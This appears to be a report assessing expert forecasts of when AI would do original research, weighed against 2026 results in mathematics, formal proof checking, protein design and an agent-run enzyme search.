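People who make this argument often add that taste is tacit, meaning that those who have it cannot put it into rules. That is true, but it is a poor reason to think that machines can't learn taste. Tacit knowledge was an obstacle to older AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand, but programs have since learned from examples to recognise faces, which nobody could write down rules for either. A better reason for doubt is that good examples of taste are scarce. It takes a long time to find out whether a question was worth pursuing, the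 outcome depends partly on luck, and the scientific literature contains few of the questions that researchers considered and dropped.

Two of the interviewees said that AI systems can already generate plenty of ideas, and that the hard part is throwing out the bad ones. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student in AI. The professor described an enormous search in which a system varies every choice that affects a model's performance and keeps whatever improves it. In a search like this, nobody needs to guess which of a thousand ideas is best if a computer can try them all.

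That answer works only where tests take few resources and produce a number. Computing power came up in eleven of the interviews as a possible limit on automated AI research, and the more of it an experiment uses, the more it matters to pick the right one. The student also argued that no score exists for the most important ideas, since often "there's no way you can predict" that an idea will change a field. But if human researchers can't recognise such ideas beforehand, a machine wouldn't need to do so to match them. A defender could reply that science still advances because many people back different ideas and a few turn out to be right. If so, machines need variety, and the lack of it in Ai2's simulation is a more serious problem for them than being unable to recognise the best ideas in advance.

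Few studies have directly tested machines' taste in research. *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI* introduces CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 real scientific events. Models could pick out a plausible research direction from several candidates, but they could not reliably predict outcomes. Picking out plausible directions is part of taste. The failure to predict outcomes counts against machines only to the extent that scientists would do better, and the future of research is hard for anyone to predict.

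The interviews are limited evidence of expert opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and did not aim for a random sample. They also asked about AI research, where experiments run on computers and often produce a score within hours or days. If taste is a bottleneck even there, it is probably a worse one in fields where an experiment takes a year.

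### Present methods will not scale

The broadest argument is that current AI lacks something essential and that nobody knows what it is. LEAP panelists with low forecasts often wrote that solving a prize problem would take "entirely new architectures". Many of them thought that the fastest progress on FrontierMath had already happened and that scores would soon level off.

A much-quoted survey suggests that most of the field agrees. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research with a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% company employees. Asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human cognition, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is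 Pouring Billions*). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that the report's 24 researchers saw in existing systems, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and gaps in causal reasoning.

The 76% is weaker support than it appears for the claim that novel science was decades away. The question gave no date, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect researchers to find the missing method within five years. It was also about general intelligence, and a system might be excellent at proving theorems but very bad at most other things. The survey supports "decades away" only if original research needs general intelligence and the breakthrough will be slow to arrive, and respondents were not asked about either assumption.

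It is also unclear what counts as scaling up. Most LEAP panelists with high forecasts thought that modest improvements to language models would be enough, particularly if the models worked with mathematicians and with tools such as Lean. Lean is a symbolic system, which manipulates explicit statements according to fixed rules. The Decoder also reports that 60% of the AAAI respondents expected at least half of the methods behind human-like thinking to be symbolic. If a language model working with a proof checker solved a famous problem, the optimists would say that existing methods had been enough, and many of the 76% could say that they had been right about scaling.

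One LEAP panelist gave a nontechnical reason to expect a long wait. Researchers now "riding the wave" of language models, the panelist wrote, would first have to accept that the alternatives they had dismissed were worth their time. This is a plausible account of how a field can get stuck, but it assumes that language models will disappoint people badly enough to make them look elsewhere, and that nobody is looking already.

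Researchers' views on how AI will progress may depend on where they work. Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One former company researcher said that insiders had seen objections from two and four years earlier turn out to be false. More sceptical interviewees replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Two-thirds of the AAAI respondents were academics, so a survey of company researchers might have given a different figure.

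The larger LEAP sample gives little support to such a divide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy staff, and finds statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. LEAP's industry group is broader than the staff of a few leading companies, so both findings could be right. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, and an employer's culture can't explain those disagreements.

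The belief that progress would soon level off did badly in at least one area. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Experts still expected general intelligence to be a long way off. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date, assuming that happens, was 2050.

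### How evidence could tell the arguments apart

All five arguments lead to late dates, but some imply slow progress in every field, and others only in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

| Argument | Where progress should be slow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models only recombine | Every field, on problems that need a new concept | A solution that specialists agree depends on a new idea |
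| Errors compound | Every field if models can't use checks; otherwise only where checking is hard | Long projects that succeed without outside checks |
| Feedback is slow or unreliable | Only where checking is hard | Rapid progress in laboratory science |
| Taste can't be trained | Choosing questions, in every field | Questions chosen by AI that researchers take up and find fruitful |
| Present methods won't scale | Every field | Major discoveries by enlarged versions of present systems |

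Mathematics is the best field for telling these arguments apart. If AI solved famous open problems while laboratory science moved slowly, that would support the feedback argument and count against the claims about recombination and scaling. The argument about taste could still hold, because people posed those problems. It would be weakened only if AI also began to pose good problems.

Differences in AI progress between fields are hard to interpret. AI companies choose where to put their effort, and some panelists expected them to favour mathematics for its prestige and its use in other research. Fast progress in mathematics might therefore partly reflect that effort. Slow progress in medicine is also ambiguous, because trials take years whoever designed the drug. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster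 discussing driverless cars compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because regulation and physical obstacles delay their use. A shortage of approved drugs could mean that AI lacks the ability to design them, or only that its ability is slow to be put to use.

The scaling argument is hard to test because, after any success, its defenders can call the method that worked a breakthrough. A fair test would require them to say beforehand which methods count as present ones, but respondents to the AAAI question each had to decide that for themselves.

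## Open problems in mathematics as a test of the forecasts

Mathematics gives the clearest test of the forecasts, because survey respondents predicted when AI would complete specific mathematical tasks and a computer can check a proof. In July 2025, the best AI systems had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, AI systems had helped settle two of the seven Millennium Prize problems and hundreds of other open questions.

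### Seventeen months of results

| Date | Result | What was at issue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Contest problems for school pupils |
| Earlier in 2026 | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | How many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Whether a smooth fluid flow can break down |
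| 6 October | OpenAI's release of 372 results | Questions from many fields, including the Unique Games conjecture |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | How sharply waves can focus |
| 6 November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Whether quantum computers have a huge advantage on random inputs |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | How evenly the prime numbers are spread |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Whether some simple-looking polynomials are hard to compute |
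| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | How fast a computer can multiply large grids of numbers |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | Whether certain operations on an infinite-dimensional space always leave a smaller part of it in place |

The early record was mixed. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), OpenAI credited GPT-5 in 2025 with solving ten open problems of Paul Erdős, but the solutions had already been published. Of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Terence Tao tracked, 14 were already in earlier papers. But *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the unit distance conjecture among the long-standing problems that were resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI.

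The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite, in a finite time. OpenAI showed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the prize rules allow. The company ran 10,000 AI agents on the problem, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. The 166-page solution extends an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same approach, and Buckmaster's account differs sharply from OpenAI's. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced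 a stronger solution on 20 November.

The October release covered so many subjects that most mathematicians could find their own field in it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, Xiaolei Wu recalls opening the group theory section and finding almost all the major open problems in the field. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error. Later that month, it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

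The invariant subspace problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. The question is whether every such operator on a Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model built an operator that doesn't. Mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces, so it matters that this one is on a Hilbert space. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the computer-checked statement is about Hilbert space.

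### What a formal proof establishes

Many of these results come with a formal proof, usually written in Lean. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving programs correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

To prove in Lean, for example, that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author has to define "even" (n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k), write the two numbers as 2a and 2b, and cite the rule that gives 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Authors can usually draw on a shared library, Mathlib, for definitions and theorems that others have already checked.

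The kernel itself could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spate of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner went further and built a checker, con-leche, that has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

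A more common weakness is that the formal statement may not match the claim in English. The kernel checks only that the steps prove the formal statement. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 formal files in OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Those papers may still be correct, but the files don't show it. A formal proof also doesn't show that anyone understands the argument, which became the main complaint in the case of the Riemann hypothesis.

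### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers. This is equivalent to saying that the number of primes up to x differs from a simple formula by at most a constant times √x log x.

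Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to solve since he was a student. He started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for certain curves over finite number systems. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov built a function that vanishes m times over at each of the curve's N points. If the function has at most D zeros, counting repeats, then mN ≤ D, so N is at most D/m, and a larger m gives a better bound for a given D.

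Vanishing many times over has no obvious counterpart for the primes, because it involves derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's explanation of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. They replaced repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, a length that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that from about that point Claude "far outpaced me".

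The work took about six weeks, and one company's AI result helped to produce another's. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with a related argument in OpenAI's release, and ends on 16 November, with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

On 20 November Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean without a conventional paper. Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they trust it. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his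 own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check. An account that people can follow will take longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims that it does not yet prove.

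Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the result alone, and that an exceptional mathematician steered the whole process. Alpöge's own account supports much of this, since he supplied the approach. But a successful collaboration can't show that the human part was indispensable. Somebody would have to test that by giving the same model the same computing power and no human guidance.

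### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

A proof that came two weeks earlier involved far less human steering. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, settled a question that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed about eighteen years before.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose values stay between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. PSI's example is f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial's value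 varies appreciably, at least one bit has an influence that is not too small given the polynomial's degree, however many bits there are.

This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after looking at its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If an influential bit always exists, an ordinary computer can read it, find the next influential bit, and continue until the answer is nearly fixed. A quantum computer would therefore be unable to answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

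People at PSI picked the conjecture and set up the run. On the third day the system produced a complete proof, which was verified in Lean. PSI then ran the system on related problems, and it improved the result twice. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the draft paper and the formal proof, and David Turturean, who developed the system, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for it.

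Experts understood this proof quickly. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the full proof and had written an exposition for other experts by the time Aaronson (2026) announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He thinks people would very probably have found a proof themselves, given some more years. He also wondered why the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, since the company had surely tried it. If he is right, one company's system failed to solve a problem that another's solved in about three days, so a leading laboratory's failure is poor evidence that AI cannot solve a problem.

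### Which milestones AI has reached

The forecasts differ in how much human help they allow, so the same proofs satisfy some of them and not others.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Reached by December 2026? | Does human direction matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, theorems (short wording) | Theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today" | Yes | Not much |
| ESPAI, theorems (full 2016 wording) | The system also works alone, does so routinely and generates the theorems | Partly | Yes |
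| ESPAI, open problems | "Long-standing unsolved problems", such as a Millennium Prize problem | Yes | Unclear |
| LEAP | AI must "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem | Yes | No |
| Metaculus | An AI system "operating independently" solves one, and a journal publishes it | No | Yes |

The LEAP forecast is simple to judge because the question required only substantial assistance from AI, and even Marcus, who stresses Alpöge's part, calls the Riemann proof joint work. The median expert had given a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, and it happened about a year after the survey.

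ESPAI respondents expected AI to accomplish the task on open problems around 2050. The task's wording does not say whether people may help, so a strict reader could refuse to count the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is harder to exclude, because its agents built on a human approach just as nearly every human mathematician does. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof needed even less direction, and other researchers had treated the conjecture as a central problem for years. Since the survey asked only what was feasible, AI reached the milestone by September 2026 at the latest.

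Whether AI has completed the theorem task, which respondents placed around 2045, depends more on the task's wording. The theorems only have to be publishable in a journal, and proofs of famous conjectures easily meet that standard. But the full text of the task, which AI Impacts introduced in 2016, required a machine to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to generate them as well. OpenAI's hundreds of results satisfy "routinely", and the PSI run nearly satisfies "autonomously". It is doubtful that AI has met the requirement to generate theorems, since people had posed most of the questions.

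Some of the results go beyond answering a question that a person had fully stated. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). People had asked what the exponent was, and many of Aaronson's colleagues were confident that it was 2, so the model had to find the right theorem as well as prove it. This is modest originality, but plenty of published mathematics has no more. A laboratory could probably already build a system that meets the full wording, though none has publicly shown one doing so.

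The Metaculus question remains open and could stay open for a while whatever AI achieves. Henry Wilton complains in the Proofs and Prompts collection that OpenAI does not submit its results to journals. Metaculus forecasters did no better than the surveyed researchers on the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Mowshowitz, they expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before Alpöge announced one.

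### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

The LEAP mathematician was wrong to expect recombination to yield only results that leading mathematicians find very easy. Experts had built research programmes around the Unique Games and Aaronson–Ambainis conjectures without proving either. It is less clear whether "recombination" is still the right description, and mathematicians' comments suggest that the distinction between recombination and novelty is less useful than it seemed.

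Roman Sauer recognised his own method in two of OpenAI's October solutions. The method replaces a manifold, the general notion of a curved space, with a related object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work. OpenAI's model applied it to two problems that Sauer considers as different as they could be, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The model's contribution was finding new uses for a published technique, and Sauer says good mathematicians do the same with the few tricks they have.

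The four experts who studied the Aaronson–Ambainis proof similarly told PSI that it draws on and extends several existing lines of work and combines them "in a rather magical way". If this is recombination, it was enough to settle a problem that people had failed to solve for most of two decades.

Other proofs appear to contain newer ideas. The Unique Games conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, no fast method can improve even slightly on the approximate answers that existing methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, gave her first impressions of the new one in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area depend on codes, which are ways of writing information with enough repetition that errors show up, and she found that OpenAI's model had invented "a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper nearly unreadable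 without AI help, and suspects that a more natural proof exists. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought that the work on VP ≠ VNP went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

These are early reactions from people who had read the proofs quickly, if at all. Marcus notes that nobody had yet drawn general lessons about mathematics from the Riemann proof, and he had heard of no new methods in it. But that was only two days after the release of 17 million lines, too soon for either observation to mean much. The results that contradicted expert opinion are better evidence. Besides the matrix exponent, Aaronson mentions a question about quantum circuits that he helped pose in 2007, to which OpenAI's model gave the opposite answer from the one most specialists expected. A system that merely reproduced the balance of opinion in its training text would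 have tried to prove the wrong answer.

Compounding errors have not been an obstacle in mathematics either, since Lean has verified a proof of 17 million lines. This fits the view that progress should be fastest where results are easy to check.

### Who chooses the problems

The argument about taste has held up better. People posed nearly all of the problems and decided that they mattered. Nicholas Williams points out in the Proofs and Prompts collection that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Brune and van Erven go further and want people to keep choosing the questions, but this is a recommendation about how mathematics should work and doesn't show that AI would choose badly.

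Taste also guides the choice of a route to a proof. Alpöge showed excellent taste in guessing that Stepanov's argument could be carried over to the primes. PSI does not report giving its system any comparable hint, yet the system reached its proof, and it must have dropped many unpromising approaches in those three days. Machines seem to have acquired a good deal of this kind of taste, perhaps because a complete proof shows that the approach worked. There is no similar test of whether a question was worth asking.

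The systems' reliability is hard to judge. Wilton objects that OpenAI has not disclosed how it picked the problems or how often it failed. If a company tries thousands of problems and publishes only the few hundred it solves, the list shows what AI can do but not how often it succeeds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. His reply answers the suspicion that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it, but it doesn't establish what share of ordinary research questions a system would solve.

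### The Fields medallists' objection

The most serious challenge to reading these results as a triumph came from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

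Until recently, the medallists argue, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, because a person could hardly solve one without it. Other mathematicians would then study and simplify the argument over many years until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies that use famous problems as benchmarks get solutions without that process, and they rush to announce them, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or credit the old ones. The medallists fear that a mass of statements known to be true but understood by nobody could ruin the problems on which young mathematicians learn.

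In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) agrees about the goal but draws a different conclusion. The mathematician Brian Conrad had called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage replies that this objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that it would make no sense now to throw away a correct proof while people learn to read it. A reader of the blog adds that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups although no single person understands all of it.

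In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that early versions of human proofs were often dreadful too. He gave up on fully understanding some celebrated results, and in one famous case a much clearer proof appeared later. Readers can now ask an AI model to explain a step, which he couldn't do as a student.

The two cases above give each side some support. Experts understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within weeks, but it drew on ideas they already knew, and they had just worked on the same problem. The Riemann proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days, but it still has no complete explanation that a number theorist could read. Understanding may follow a proof quickly, perhaps with AI's help, but so far it has done so only where specialists already knew the problem and the relevant ideas.

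None of this makes the forecasts more accurate, because respondents estimated when AI would prove theorems and solve problems, and no item required anyone to learn from the result. The medallists' point does affect what people can infer from the milestones, since AI has solved famous problems but has not yet shown that it can produce theory that others use.

### What is still open

The most famous remaining problem is P versus NP. Suppose someone wants to find 300 people on a social network who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. The question is whether every problem with easily checked solutions also has a fast way of finding them. Nearly all specialists think the answer is no.

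The result of 23 November settles an algebraic relative of this question. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least for methods that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant. That grows faster than any fixed power of n, as the conjecture required. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a separate proof with a slightly weaker bound later the same day. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either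 proof shows to be necessary.

An ordinary program can do much more than add and multiply, so ruling out a fast one is harder. Varun Kanade of Oxford, whom 张 also quotes, thinks it will take new mathematical methods. After the matrix result, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far", partly because he had never expected that result to be much easier than P versus NP. Mowshowitz reports that prediction market odds of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week, and considers the jump an overreaction.

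Fortnow disagrees with Aaronson. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. He believes that settling it requires techniques that AI won't find on its own. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs, and had not imagined that it would be finding the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

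## Laboratory science and AI research as a test of the forecasts

Many LEAP panelists argued that slow or expensive feedback holds AI back. If so, AI should have achieved less in laboratory science and AI research than in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof. A new protein has to be made and tested, which usually takes weeks, and finding out whether an idea improves a large AI model may take a great deal of computing power. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most of the recent discoveries made with AI did come in areas where verification is relatively fast.

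ESPAI respondents gave no dates for biology, so results there can test only the reasons for expecting slow progress. They did give dates for two AI research tasks, 2035 for replicating a good machine-learning paper and 2042 for writing one.

### AI as an assistant

In much everyday research, people run the project and ask a model for help. Liao and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT messages of academic scientists, who typically worked this way, asking for help once they had a specific question. The scientists used ChatGPT heavily, sending at least 275 messages each on average, but the study did not measure whether their research improved.

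Researchers are writing more papers. arXiv, where many scientists post work before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv announced a limit of two papers a month for each submitter from 1 October, as a stopgap response to AI, and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October. The growth therefore probably comes from many authors rather than a few prolific ones, though co-authors can get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

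One would expect this if AI had made papers much easier to write without making good questions easier to find. But it is only weak evidence that AI adds no depth, because a total doesn't show whether the number of excellent papers also rose.

### Designing proteins

AI has done more of the work in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can attach to. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, so researchers try to design "binders", small proteins that attach to a chosen target. They normally use several specialised AI models in turn. The first, such as RFdiffusion, generates a shape, and the second finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. A third predicts the folded structure so that researchers can discard unpromising designs. A laboratory then makes the remaining proteins and tests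 whether they bind.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of having Claude, its general-purpose model, run such a pipeline. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets, and that 14 of the 15 targets had at least one confirmed binder. Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15%. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Some of the best designs bound their targets several times more tightly than any previously published binder.

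Anthropic also compared Claude with people. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that one Claude model had a 40% success rate against the protein RBX1, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier Adaptyv competition. The gap is large, but the average entrant is a lower standard than the best one, and design tools may have improved since the competition.

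In November, OpenAI tested whether a general-purpose model could design protein shapes itself, without a specialised model to generate them. For the target IL-7Rα, for example, the model first proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the fit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) describes two rounds of tests by a protein company, Onava. In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders, but specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. In the second, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies.

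| Project | What the general-purpose model did | What else contributed | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, binders | Ran the design campaign | Existing design tools | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |
| OpenAI, binders | Designed the shapes | Specialised models for sequences and selection | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| OpenAI, small antibodies | Rewrote the three binding loops | Six existing antibodies | 128 of 182 (70%) |
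| OpenAI, therapeutic antibodies | Rewrote fragments | Five existing antibodies | 179 of 272 (66%) |

In the last two rows, most of each antibody was already in place, which makes the task easier than starting from nothing, so the high rates don't mean that the model had become much better at design. The gap between the two sets of binders is also hard to interpret, because the companies chose different targets and only Claude could use specialised tools throughout.

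Each of OpenAI's five targets had at least one binder, but the number varied widely. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 binders for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from roughly 28% to less than 2%.

The original paper on RFdiffusion reported a rate of 19%, so the general-purpose model has not clearly matched a specialised one in the laboratory. On a computer benchmark for designing a protein around a given structural feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that its models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence and that some benchmark results may reflect memorised data.

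These molecules are new, and designing them counts as solving a posed problem because people chose the targets and defined success. They are not yet drugs, since binding is an early step. Researchers still have to test whether a protein is stable, safe and has the intended biological effect without affecting other proteins. These results cannot confirm or refute the LEAP experts' forecasts for sales of drugs discovered with AI.

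### The enzyme search

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports a search for unknown enzymes in which the company gave its agents more freedom. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of much gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria. Anthropic wanted to find out whether AI could make such discoveries systematically.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists gave AI agents one brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents had a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people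 to review.

An agent made the main discovery while following a tangent. Reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The system has an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 short repeats, but none of the genes that normally accompany CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

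It is disputed how much the agents did by themselves. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

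If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case shows that AI can search a huge database quickly, but is much weaker evidence that it can recognise what matters there. If the agents reached the finding independently, they did in a day something that a specialist group had also thought worth pursuing, which would be good evidence of ability even though the Copenhagen team made the finding first. The agents' complete instructions and logs would help to show how much guidance they had.

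By Anthropic's account, the search is a modest counterexample to the argument about taste. People chose the question, but an agent noticed an anomaly and decided to follow it up, and many scientific questions begin that way. People still had to judge which of the 19 reports deserved an experiment.

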